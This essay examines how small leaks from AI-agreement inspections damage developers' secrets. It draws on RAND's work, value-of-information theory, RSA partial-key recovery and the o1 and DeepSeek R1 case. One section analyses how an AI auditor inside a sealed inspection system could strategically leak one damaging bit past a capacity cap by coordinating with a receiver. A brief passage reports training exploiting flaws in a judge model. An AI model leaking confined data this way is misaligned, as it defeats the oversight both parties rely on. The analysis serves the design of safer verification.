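# Which secrets of AI development are damaged by small leaks

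## What AI developers keep secret and how an inspection could leak it

The secrets that artificial intelligence (AI) developers keep from their rivals vary enormously in length. A trained model is a file that can run to hundreds of gigabytes. Other secrets fit in a sentence, such as the fact that a certain training method works, or that a certain setting should be ten times smaller than most people assume. Overhearing such a sentence in a corridor may help a rival more than stealing a gigabyte of the model file, because skilled engineers can start testing the idea the next morning, while a small fragment of the file will not run.

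The difference matters for any agreement that sets rules for AI development. Someone has to check that the parties follow the rules, and a check is useful only if some information leaves the developer's premises. Whether a small amount of information is harmless depends on which facts it could reveal.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a discovery short enough to state in a sentence during CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. In 2019 and 2020, a group at OpenAI that included Amodei noticed that AI systems with fairly simple algorithms get better at cognitive tasks of every kind when they train on more data with more computation. It measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would continue at costs of up to $10 billion.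 Amodei recalled that the idea seemed unlikely at the time and that many people inside and outside OpenAI did not accept it. A rival who overheard it in 2019 would therefore also have needed a reason to believe it.

OpenAI discovered an audio recorder behind a conference-room television, and prosecutors charged an engineer with planting it, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The criminal complaint does not detail what the engineer might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. That statement covers the large files but not what people said in the room. An hour of talk comes to roughly 9,000 words, or about 50 kilobytes of text.

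### Bits, bytes and the kinds of secret

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities, so k bits cut it by a factor of 2^k, and ten bits single out one possibility in 1,024. Eight bits make a byte, enough for one character of plain English text. A kilobyte is a thousand bytes, about half a page of text, and a gigabyte is a billion bytes.

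The table applies these units to the main kinds of secret. The examples are invented and the lengths are rough.

| Kind of secret | What it is | Example | Rough length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that, with the code that runs them, are the model | 100 billion numbers of two bytes each | 200 gigabytes |
| Hyperparameter | A setting that the developer chooses before training, as opposed to a weight, which the model learns during it | A learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) of 0.0003 | 6 bytes as text; 4 bits if a rival already expects one of 16 equally likely values |
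| Architecture | The arrangement of layers and operations inside the model | 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide | Under 100 bytes for a variant of a known design; perhaps a kilobyte for the core of a new one |
| Data mixture | The proportions in which training uses different kinds of text or other data | Half web pages, a quarter computer code, a quarter books and papers | About 70 bits for ten sources, each to the nearest percent |
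| Training compute | The total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model | 5 × 10^25 operations | 3 to 4 bits to place the figure within a factor of two, if a rival already knows it within a factor of a thousand |
| Training recipe | The set of choices (method, settings, order of stages) by which a developer trains a model | Train on web text, then on more mathematics, then reward correct answers to test problems | A few hundred bytes in outline; about a megabyte as 25,000 lines of code |

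Most of these are short secrets, whose useful content takes up between a few bits and about a kilobyte. Weights are a bulk secret, useful only to someone who obtains a large part of a very large file. The training recipe could be either, because an experienced team may need only an outline, while a weaker one would want the code.

### The prover, the verifier and the checks

Suppose two states agree to cap training compute, or two firms agree to hold back any model that fails certain safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security for the parties. The prover is the company or government whose AI activity is open to inspection. The verifier is the government body or third party that checks it. An honest prover wants to show the verifier that it keeps the rules without revealing anything else.

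Agreements of this sort are under discussion. IFP, a US think tank, notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post, describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI development. The parties to a deal could also open their research to each other, as the post's title suggests, and most of the secrets in the table would then need no protection from the verifier. Parties unwilling to go that far would still need limits on leakage.

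Baker and colleagues observe that arms control has historically depended on inspection methods that avoided leaking serious security secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. In AI the two overlap, because the same weights and algorithms can have both commercial and strategic value. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) add in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. An inspection method that exposes too much may therefore prevent an agreement.

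The checks a verifier would make are fairly settled. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three tasks, which are locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out an oversized training run, and confirming that model evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) are authentic. Each check on models and their training could expose secrets. To confirm how much compute a run used, the verifier may re-run part of the declared work on separate hardware, which requires the training code, with its hyperparameters, and some of the data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) also includes re-running as a way to interpret readings of electrical power. Confirming that the model under test is the one in use requires comparing code and weights, which contain the architecture. Evaluation results disclose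 how capable the model is, perhaps in fields such as cyberattack where a government would rather not say. The verifier also needs to keep the test questions secret, since a prover who knows them can prepare the model for them.

The usual way to limit leaks is to let a great deal of information into a sealed computer and very little out. Baker and colleagues propose computing clusters whose security both parties can confirm, which would release little more than a verdict on compliance. The designs in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) rely on hashes, short fingerprints that commit the prover to a record without disclosing it. The prover later shows that the record matches. The verdict itself can still leak information. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier's tests might extract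 more than is appropriate, but reply that a pass-or-fail output leaves little room for this. That reply is strong for weights but weaker for short secrets, because one verdict can carry one bit, and 70 well-chosen verdicts could reveal the ten-source data mixture in the table.

Cryptographers call a check zero knowledge if the verifier confirms a claim and learns nothing about the hidden data beyond what the claim itself reveals. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether checks on AI systems that work with confidential data can meet this standard, and cites proven limits on efficient checking that hold even without a privacy requirement. A zero-knowledge check also doesn't hide the claim itself, so a rival who learns that a training run stayed under 10^26 operations has an upper bound on the computation used.

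If the parties can't prevent all leakage, they can set a leakage limit, which caps how many bits about the prover's secrets may reach the verifier in a given time. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a design in which an AI auditor answers the verifier's questions from inside a sealed environment. Its cap is about 80 bits a session, which may be a small or a large leak depending on the secret.

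### RAND's account of algorithmic insights

Researchers have studied short secrets less than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sets out what it would take to protect these short secrets. It defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for example by making them more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition covers discoveries about training (such as architectures and ways to clean data), techniques that improve a model at little expense after its main training, and methods that make a finished model faster or better in use. It excludes weights, raw datasets, compute and anything already public.

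The report relies mostly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed eight people and held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, ten in person and ten contributing asynchronously. The experts rated how feasible each method of theft would be for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a leading state with up to $1 billion for a single operation. The final catalogue has 44 methods, of which 38 come from RAND's 2024 report on securing weights and six are new. Five of the new methods concern what people know, say or display: former employees, conversations that coax facts out of staff, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder.

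The panel leaned heavily towards security, with four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence and three in hardware security, but only one participant with expertise in AI research. It was therefore better suited to questions about how thieves operate than to judging what an insight is worth.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight by six properties. Four affect how hard it is to protect. Size is how much information it contains and how technically intricate it is. One person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode, while a custom training pipeline may fill tens of thousands of lines. Access is who needs the insight to do their job. Medium is where it resides, which may be code, slides, weights or somebody's memory, and often several of these. Observability is how much of it outsiders can infer from the system's behaviour or other external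 signals. The other two affect what a thief gains. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful and how long before another party finds it independently.

RAND considered spies, criminals and careless staff, and none of the 44 methods involves an inspector working under an agreement, but the same properties apply to inspections. A secret's size determines how many bits a channel must carry to leak all of it. An inspection widens access and adds new media, because logs and test results may hold traces of facts that were previously only in code and in people's heads. Observability helps the inspectors, because revealing a feature that rivals can already infer from the public product does the developer little harm. Shelf life determines how long a leakage limit has to hold. A cap of five bits a month will protect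 a 60-bit secret that goes stale within a few months, but after a year the whole secret could have leaked.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that an insight's strategic value does not appear to correlate strongly with how inherently easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Its inventors published it in 2017, but workshop participants attested that it is compact enough for an overheard phone call or a casual conversation at a party to have given it away. The finding is a judgement by the researchers and their experts, who computed no correlation coefficient. It still undermines the hope that the most valuable facts are also the largest and therefore partly protected by their size.

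RAND did not try to measure how much damage the theft of particular insights would do. Its closest estimate is in a fictional scenario, in which an employee pastes a complete training recipe into a chat channel open to dozens of colleagues. RAND values that recipe at hundreds of millions of dollars in saved compute, but does not estimate what a thief would gain from a tenth of it or from a single line.

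### Three losses that "value" can mean

Anyone making such an estimate would first have to decide whose loss or gain to count. One option is to count the rival's gain, which depends on the rival. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a stolen recipe helps only those with the chips, data and engineers to use it, although a thief without them could sell it to someone better equipped. A well-equipped rival can save a lot of compute. The report cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold reduction each year. At that pace, a developer who is one year behind in methods alone needs about three times as much compute to get the same result.

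The lead an owner loses through a leak is separate from what the recipients save. If a technique that put one company a year ahead leaks to five competitors, each may save a moderate sum while the owner loses the whole year. If it leaks to a university group that sells nothing, the group gains but the owner's position hardly changes. If a competitor would have found the technique next month anyway, the owner loses only a month of lead over that competitor, however much the technique cost to discover.

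States also worry about what a foreign government learns about their strength. An adversary can judge from a compute total or an evaluation score whether it is ahead or behind, even though it can't build anything from either. Baker and colleagues consider a related kind of information, declarations of who owns AI chips and where, less sensitive than declarations of how the chips are used, which would contain weights and algorithms. They concede that an adversary could in theory use the ownership and location declarations to pick military targets, but add that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Any agreement reveals some information of this kind, with the prover's consent, because a verifier who confirms that a training run stayed below the ceiling learns something about the prover's strength. A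 leakage limit can therefore apply only to what gets out beyond that.

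## How much of a secret's value goes with the first few bits

To set a leakage limit, the parties need to know how the damage grows with each leaked bit. The value curve plots the share of a secret's value that the owner has lost against the number of bits leaked. If value means the rival's gain, a simple model of search produces the curve.

### The search model

Suppose a rival knows that the right training recipe is one of N candidates, considers them all equally likely, and spends c to test each one. On average the rival finds the right recipe about halfway through the list, after spending about cN/2. If k bits leak, only N/2^k candidates remain and the average cost is divided by 2^k, so the leak saves 1 − 1/2^k of the original cost. The first bit saves half of the original cost, the second a quarter and the third an eighth.

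A rival searching for the right recipe among 1,024 candidates, at $1 million per test, would spend about $512 million on average. If three bits leak, 128 candidates remain and the average cost falls to about $64 million. The secret has then lost 87.5% of its value, even though the rival still lacks seven of the ten bits.

A rival who can run only ten tests gains much less from the same three bits. This rival starts with a 1% chance of finding the recipe, and each bit doubles that chance until the seventh, which leaves only eight recipes and makes finding the right one certain.

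| Bits leaked | Recipes left | Average cost of a full search | Chance of success with ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | $512 million | 1% |
| 1 | 512 | $256 million | 2% |
| 3 | 128 | $64 million | 8% |
| 5 | 32 | $16 million | 31% |
| 6 | 16 | $8 million | 63% |
| 7 | 8 | $4 million | 100% |

How much damage each leaked bit does depends on the rival as well as the secret. Most of the damage comes from the first two or three bits when the rich rival gets them, but from the sixth and seventh when the poor one does.

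An encryption key of 256 random bits is an extreme case, with 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. Three leaked bits cut the average search by 87.5%, as they do for the recipes, but nobody could have carried out that search anyway. Suppose a rival can try 2^80 keys, or about 10^24. The three bits raise the chance of success from 1 in 2^176 to 1 in 2^173, which makes no practical difference. The rival needs 176 leaked bits to be certain of finding the key. In general, a rival who can run T tests is certain to find a secret with N possible values after log2(N/T) leaked bits, rounded up.

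In a real search, a leak saves little if it only confirms a recipe the rival already strongly suspects. The rival may also distrust the leak, but a doubtful hint can still save many tests. If a hint names the correct half of the list nine times in ten, a rival who searches that half first needs about 0.3N tests on average instead of 0.5N, a 40% saving from only about half a bit of information.

### Early, threshold and gradual loss

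The rich rival's curve shows early loss, where the rival can already afford the search and every bit shortens it. The encryption key shows threshold loss. The rival can't afford the search until it knows enough about the key, and then the secret loses almost all its value at once. The threshold depends on the rival's budget, so a secret can move from threshold loss to early loss as tests get cheaper or rivals get richer.

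A secret loses value gradually when each part of it is useful by itself. An example is a list of 50 independent engineering fixes, each of which takes 100 bytes (800 bits) to describe and cuts running costs by the same small amount. Each fix that leaks gives away a fiftieth of the value, so the loss grows almost in proportion to the number of bits leaked. This holds only if the fixes are equally valuable. If one fix is worth as much as the other 49 together, someone who chooses what to leak can give away half the value in the first 800 bits.

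### Secrets whose parts determine the rest

Some secrets can be worked out in full from one part. Cryptographers have studied this most closely in RSA, a widely used scheme for encryption and digital signatures. The owner of an RSA key picks two large random prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, N, along with a second number, e, usually 65,537. Anyone who finds p can compute the private key, but p is far too large to find by trying candidates.

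*Survey*, a 2024 review by De Micheli and Heninger of ways to recover keys from partial information, reports that half the bits of p are enough to recover the rest if they are consecutive and at either end of the number. For a 2,048-bit N, p has 1,024 bits, so 512 leaked bits yield the other 512 through Coppersmith's method. *SAT and Lattice Reduction for Integer Factorization* (2024) illustrates the method with a toy example. N is 16,803,551, and the attacker knows that one of its factors is 2,830 plus some small number x, so 2,830 + x is a multiple of the unknown factor. The method combines this expression with N to build a new equation that has the same solution but holds in ordinary rather than modular arithmetic, where it is easy to solve. The solution is x = 7, which gives 16,803,551 = 2,837 × 5,923. Anyone could find x here in a few tries, but the method also works when x has 2^512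 possible values.

A leak of p is therefore worth almost nothing until it includes about half the bits, and then it is worth as much as all of p. An attacker with slightly fewer bits than that can guess the missing ones. With 500 of the 512 bits needed, this means running the method up to 4,096 times.

Redundancy can lower the threshold further. Software often stores an RSA private key as six related secret numbers to speed up calculation, and De Micheli and Heninger show that any one of them is enough to compute the rest. For a 2,048-bit key, the six numbers total about 7,200 bits, so 512 well-placed bits, or 7% of the total, are enough to recover the whole key. Heninger and Shacham (2008), in *Reconstructing RSA Private Keys from Random Key Bits*, also recovered keys with a small e from 27% of their bits at random positions, and observed a threshold in their experiments.

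It also matters which bits leak. As *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* (2026) recounts, Boneh, Durfee and Frankel proved in 1998 that when the public exponent e is very small, the lowest quarter of the private exponent's bits is enough to recover the whole key. The top half contains twice as many bits but is useless to an attacker, who can already compute it from the public key after guessing a multiplier smaller than e.

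Schemes based on discrete logarithms, another hard mathematical problem, however, seem to resist recovery of the whole key from part of it, according to a 2022 abstract by the cryptographer Alexander May from TCG CREST, a research institute. Contrary to common belief, several newer schemes meant to withstand quantum computers do not resist it.

AI secrets can also determine one another, though more loosely. A rival who knows a model's size and training compute can estimate how much text it was trained on, because compute is roughly proportional to size multiplied by the amount of text. Separate limits on how much leaks about each of these three facts would therefore protect less than they appear to.

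### The most that a given number of bits can be worth

The search model assumes that each bit splits the candidates into equal halves. In the mid-1960s, the Soviet physicist Ruslan Stratonovich worked with Grishanin on a more general theory, which covers any way of using the bits. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (Belavkin, 2014) defines the value of I bits as the highest expected payoff that a decision-maker can reach with at most I bits of information about the unknown facts. This best-case definition suits a leak in which someone chooses the most useful content.

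Stratonovich showed that this value never falls as I grows, and that no bit adds more than the one before it. This is consistent with later bits adding the most for the rival who can run ten tests, because the definition limits average information. Suppose a channel has a one-in-seven chance of revealing seven bits, which narrow 1,024 recipes to eight, and otherwise reveals nothing. It carries one bit on average, but gives the rival about a 15% chance of success, compared with 2% from a single bit that halves the list. A limit only on average leakage would allow rare leaks of the whole secret.

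Stratonovich also defined a stricter version that limits the number of different messages the decision-maker could receive. With two possible messages, the same rival can't do better than 2%. Belavkin notes that the versions become equivalent asymptotically, but a rival who wants one recipe faces the decision only once, so limiting the number of possible messages is safer for an inspection. *A Generalization of the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (2022) extends the theory to several other measures of leakage and to the trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

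Computer scientists who study leaks from software have also come to measure them by what an adversary gains. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) assigns a benefit to each guess an adversary might make. The adversary may benefit from a guess that is close to the secret, or from learning a part or a property of it. The benefit can also depend on guessing correctly within a set number of tries, as it does for the rival with ten tests. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) formally defines this case.

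*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes a general limit called the "miracle" theorem. It implies that a channel with 2^k possible messages can multiply an adversary's expected gain by at most 2^k, whatever the adversary wants, as long as no outcome counts as a loss. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) calls the underlying measure the most robust estimate of leakage. The rival with ten tests reaches the limit, since three bits raise the chance from 1% to 8%.

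The theorem limits how much a leak can multiply an adversary's chance of guessing the secret, so the protection it offers depends on what that chance was before the leak. A chance of 1 in 2^176 is still negligible after being multiplied by eight. But if the adversary already has even odds on a yes-or-no question, a single leaked bit is enough to double that chance to certainty.

### When a very small leak is worth nothing

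In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, a very small amount of information has zero marginal value. In a variation on the recipe example, suppose the recipe is worth $100 million to a rival and searching for it costs $512 million. Each leaked bit halves that cost. After two bits the search still costs $128 million, so the rival doesn't start it and the bits are worth nothing. The third bit lowers the cost to $64 million, so the rival searches and expects to gain about $36 million.

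De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, would call this rival "confident". They prove that information has value only if it might change which choice is best, and small changes in belief don't change a confident decision-maker's choice. They contrast this with an "undecided" decision-maker, who is indifferent between options, and a "flexible" one, who can adjust a choice by degrees. In their insurance example, a customer learns that the probability of a loss is slightly higher or lower than expected. The news is worth nothing to someone who is far from buying insurance. For someone indifferent between buying and not buying, its value is proportional to the size of the change. Someone who already has insurance adjusts the level of cover, and the value is proportional to the square of the change, so a change one tenth as large is worth one hundredth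 as much.

*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions for the 1984 result. The unknown fact and the signal about it can each take only finitely many values. The signal's probabilities must change smoothly as information increases from zero. The decision-maker must have a best choice that changes continuously with the information and, at zero information, is the same whatever the signal. Under these conditions, a slight increase in information at first only changes how often each signal precedes the same action. The probabilities still add up to one, so the effects on the payoff cancel out.

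Chade and Schlee also give examples in which the result fails. In one, the true state is +1 or −1 with equal odds, and the decision-maker picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number multiplied by the state. Without information, every choice has an expected payoff of zero, so even a small hint breaks the tie and has value. In another, a signal rarely appears but reveals the true state whenever it does. They consider their conditions strong, but add that the zero-value result is hard to rule out in a general model.

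Several of the result's conditions are doubtful for AI secrets. The result concerns the limit as the amount of information shrinks to zero, but an inspection verdict can deliver a whole bit at once. Rivals also make all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to fund a large training run, and may be nearly undecided. One overheard sentence can also be the rare signal that reveals everything.

The parties to an agreement may not know which rivals are undecided. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a test that does not require this knowledge. Roughly, if beliefs move far less than in proportion to the amount of information as that amount approaches zero, the first bit of leakage has zero marginal value for everybody. Otherwise, it has positive marginal value for some decision-maker. Steady observation of a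 noisy reading does not meet the condition for zero value. De Lara and Gossner calculate that watching such a reading for a short time has zero marginal value for a confident observer but infinite marginal value for an undecided one.

The result also depends on who selects the information. Whitmeyer (2024) proves in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that if the selection is the best possible for the decision-maker, even the smallest amount of information has positive marginal value. If the selection is the worst possible, the marginal value at the start is almost always zero. An inspection may contain a strategic sender, meaning someone or something that chooses to use a small channel to send the most damaging fact. Such a sender could help even the rival who valued the recipe at $100 million. The sender could split the list into groups of 100 and 924 recipes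 and report which group contains the right one. About one time in ten it is the small group, and the rival can then search at a profit of about $50 million. On average the report is worth $4.8 million and carries less than half a bit, whereas a full bit that halves the list is worth nothing.

### Why a cap on bits may not cap harm

Schroeder de Witt argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) that such senders break the usual link between the size of a leak and the damage it does. The argument builds on a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which must send its owner a bill that might leak some of the data. Lampson advised closing such channels or, failing that, reducing their capacity. In an inspection, the prover is the customer, the software or person that examines the prover's secrets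 is the service, and the verdict is the bill.

The argument has four premises:

1. A useful system has to report something, so some channel always remains.
2. The sender and the receiver are strategic, which means that they can reason about what to send and how to interpret it.
3. They share enough background knowledge to settle on which fact a message concerns, without using any of the channel's capacity to agree on it.
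4. At least one fact in the confidential data is both short and very damaging.

If all four are true, the channel needs to carry only the answer to one well-chosen question, which may be a single bit. A cap on the channel's capacity then still limits how many bits leak but doesn't limit the harm.

The first premise holds for every inspection. The second holds for a disloyal human inspector and could hold for an AI auditor. Schroeder de Witt argues that AI agents, unlike ordinary programs, generally have no complete specification to check their behaviour against. For the third premise, the note cites experiments in which language models settled on the same conventions without communicating, and preliminary work suggesting that agents coordinate more reliably when they have shared materials and repeated contact. The note itself contains no experiment. The fourth premise holds for some AI secrets,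 such as whether an expensive new method works.

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers already measured leaks by an adversary's gain, and claims only the point about confinement as new. The argument is also compatible with the miracle theorem, since one doubling is enough to take an adversary from even odds on a yes-or-no fact to certainty.

Schroeder de Witt accepts that a cap on bits limits harm if the sender is not strategic, if the parties lack the shared knowledge to single out a damaging fact, or if the channel's capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact. That entropy is the average number of bits needed to state the fact.

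A small leak is much less likely to do damage if the sender isn't strategic, meaning that it doesn't choose which bits to leak. Suppose a one-gigabyte record contains ten critical bits. A program that leaks 80 bits at random would hit one of the ten about once in ten million sessions, while a strategic sender could include all ten every time. Both parties can confirm that a short program comparing a compute total with a ceiling isn't strategic, because they can read its code. But the verifier must not be free to choose the questions, since well-chosen questions can draw damaging answers even from a program that isn't strategic. It is much harder to confirm that an AI auditor that answers free-form questions is safe.

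The condition about shared knowledge is the least reliable. Any two competent AI engineers would probably agree on which facts about a rival's training run matter most, and human conspirators can agree on such a fact before the inspection starts. Schroeder de Witt concedes that it is unclear what tools could control common knowledge.

Taken literally, the capacity condition is too weak. The recipe in the search model has ten bits of entropy, so a three-bit channel satisfies the condition, yet three bits save the rich rival 87.5% of the search. One could reply that those three bits are then the damaging fact. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt asks for a channel that carries almost no information about the fact in question. This stricter condition protects secrets that lose much of their value with the first few bits. A channel of a few dozen bits easily meets it for a random 256-bit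 key, but for a yes-or-no fact at even odds, any channel that can deliver a single freely chosen verdict fails.

The search model limits what a one-bit fact can be worth to a rival who could discover it independently. If only two candidates remain, one test identifies the right one, so the leak saves the rival at most the cost of that test and the time it takes. A single bit can therefore be worth $100 million only if the test is very expensive, the delay is very costly, or the rival cannot run the test.

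## The fact that a method works: reasoning models after OpenAI's o1

OpenAI revealed a yes-or-no fact of this kind on 12 September 2024, when it announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Rivals learned that a model could be trained to do this well, but not how OpenAI had done it.

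### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the method only in general terms, as large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI also reported that o1 kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest US high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%.

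In the announcement, OpenAI did not explain what it rewarded, which problems it trained the model on, how large the model was or how much compute the training took. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary that the model wrote. It cited competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation. But it published o1-preview's chains of thought for several difficult problems, so rivals could see what successful reasoning looked like.

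How much a rival learned from the news that the method worked depended on what it already believed. A laboratory that had given the method a 20% chance of working gained about 2.3 bits of information, while one that was already 90% sure gained about 0.15 bits.

### Four months of replications

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced a model called k0-math in mid-November 2024. The company told Global Times that k0-math beat o1-preview, the early version OpenAI had released in September, and the smaller o1-mini on four sets of exam and introductory competition problems. On the AIME, it reached 83% of o1-mini's best score.

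DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The preview scored higher than o1-preview in mathematics and about the same in programming. Alibaba followed later that month with QwQ-32B-Preview, which solved 50% of the AIME problems. All three companies were trying to match o1-preview, which solved only 45% of those problems, well below OpenAI's best result.

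The full o1 had its first close rivals in January 2025. One was Moonshot's k1.5, which Longport counted as the company's third major upgrade in three months, after k0-math and a December model that reasons about images. *Kimi k1.5* (Moonshot, 2025) reports a score of 77.5% on the AIME. DeepSeek's R1 came out the same month, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports 79.8% on the same test, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. R1 still trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions, 71.5% to 75.7%. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its method, so anyone who started after January had far more to work from than the knowledge that such a method worked.

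### What DeepSeek needed besides the fact

The core of DeepSeek's method fits in a few sentences. The company first trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program rewards those that match the known solution or, for programming problems, pass a set of tests. Another program checks the format. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes the answers with positive scores more likely. If four of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

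An engineer could pass that paragraph on in one conversation, but it would not have been enough to build R1, because the method needs a capable model to start from. Guo and colleagues first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (weights), whose answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming meaningfully more accurate. They saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. R1 starts from a model with 671 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text).

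The method also needs a reward that rises only when the answers improve. When DeepSeek used a second model to judge how helpful the answers were, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the training had exploited flaws in the judge. DeepSeek therefore relied mainly on problems with checkable answers, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 from programming contests. The contest sites do not publish their tests, so DeepSeek used an earlier model to write tests and filtered them against solutions known to be right or wrong. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Turning the model into a product took several more stages of training and about 800,000 further examples.

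DeepSeek says these stages took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at rental prices. That figure excludes the trials with smaller models and the starting model, whose final training run cost a reported $5.6 million in compute, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

R1-Zero cost $202,000, which is little for a company of DeepSeek's size, but knowing in advance that the method worked could still have been valuable. One failed test would not have settled the matter, as the trials with small models show. Suppose a laboratory gives the method a 20% chance of working. Suppose also that, if the method works, each attempt has an independent 25% chance of success, because the model may be too small or the reward badly designed. After four failures, the laboratory should give the method only a 7% chance of working and a fifth attempt less than a 2% chance of success. A laboratory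 that knows the method has worked elsewhere would still give the fifth attempt 25%. Much of the value of knowing that a method works may be that it gives a team a reason to continue after failures that would otherwise have persuaded it to stop.

### Whether the announcement caused the replications

The timing suggests that knowing the method worked helped other companies. Two of them matched o1 about four months after hearing of it, although language models and reinforcement learning had both been available for years. Moonshot's paper *Kimi k1.5* reports that earlier published work combining the two had not produced competitive results. In September 2024, o1 gave research directors choosing between methods the first public example of this one succeeding on such a scale, and OpenAI said that more compute would bring further gains.

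However, the speed of a replication is hard to interpret, because the faster a rival finishes, the less of the work it can have begun after the announcement. Nine or ten weeks is very little time to collect problems, write the training software, work through failed attempts and train a presentable model, so Moonshot and DeepSeek had probably done some of this before the announcement.

Other laboratories were certainly interested. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview with three of o1's researchers, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, calls combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning used in the Go program AlphaGo "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". Anthropic's models had for some months been writing thoughts that users could not see, as the newsletter article *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* points out. This is weaker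 evidence, because a model can write hidden thoughts without reinforcement learning to improve them.

Much of the groundwork was public too. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison describes o1 as an extension of the "think step by step" prompt, which researchers had published in May 2022. DeepSeek's researchers published their scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited DeepSeek with adding new ideas to other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*.

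Statements from people at both OpenAI and DeepSeek suggest that DeepSeek discovered the method independently. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But Chen was judging from DeepSeek's paper, and a team can work out a method independently after hearing that one exists. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek describe an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba released in August 2024. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. If DeepSeek ran this experiment before 12 September, it already had small-scale evidence that the method worked when OpenAI's announcement settled the question. The paper's wording places the experiment before o1's launch, but it is ambiguous, because the stated purpose was to use a model that had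 never seen a reasoning model's output, which required only that the model be released before o1.

A third explanation is that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, alleged this in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper, could not rule it out, but he told Scientific American that other laboratories' replications suggest the recipe works without OpenAI's outputs (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

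Dated internal records could separate influence from independent discovery. If DeepSeek and Moonshot moved many of their chips to reinforcement learning in the weeks after OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, the announcement probably prompted the move. Successful runs in July or August would show that they did not need the announcement. It would also help to know when DeepSeek gave up its main alternatives. Outsiders could compare o1 with methods that a developer used for a long time without announcing. If rivals found those just as quickly, announcements matter less than they seem to. But the press had reported on OpenAI's project, codenamed Strawberry, that summer, so some of the news was out before the announcement.

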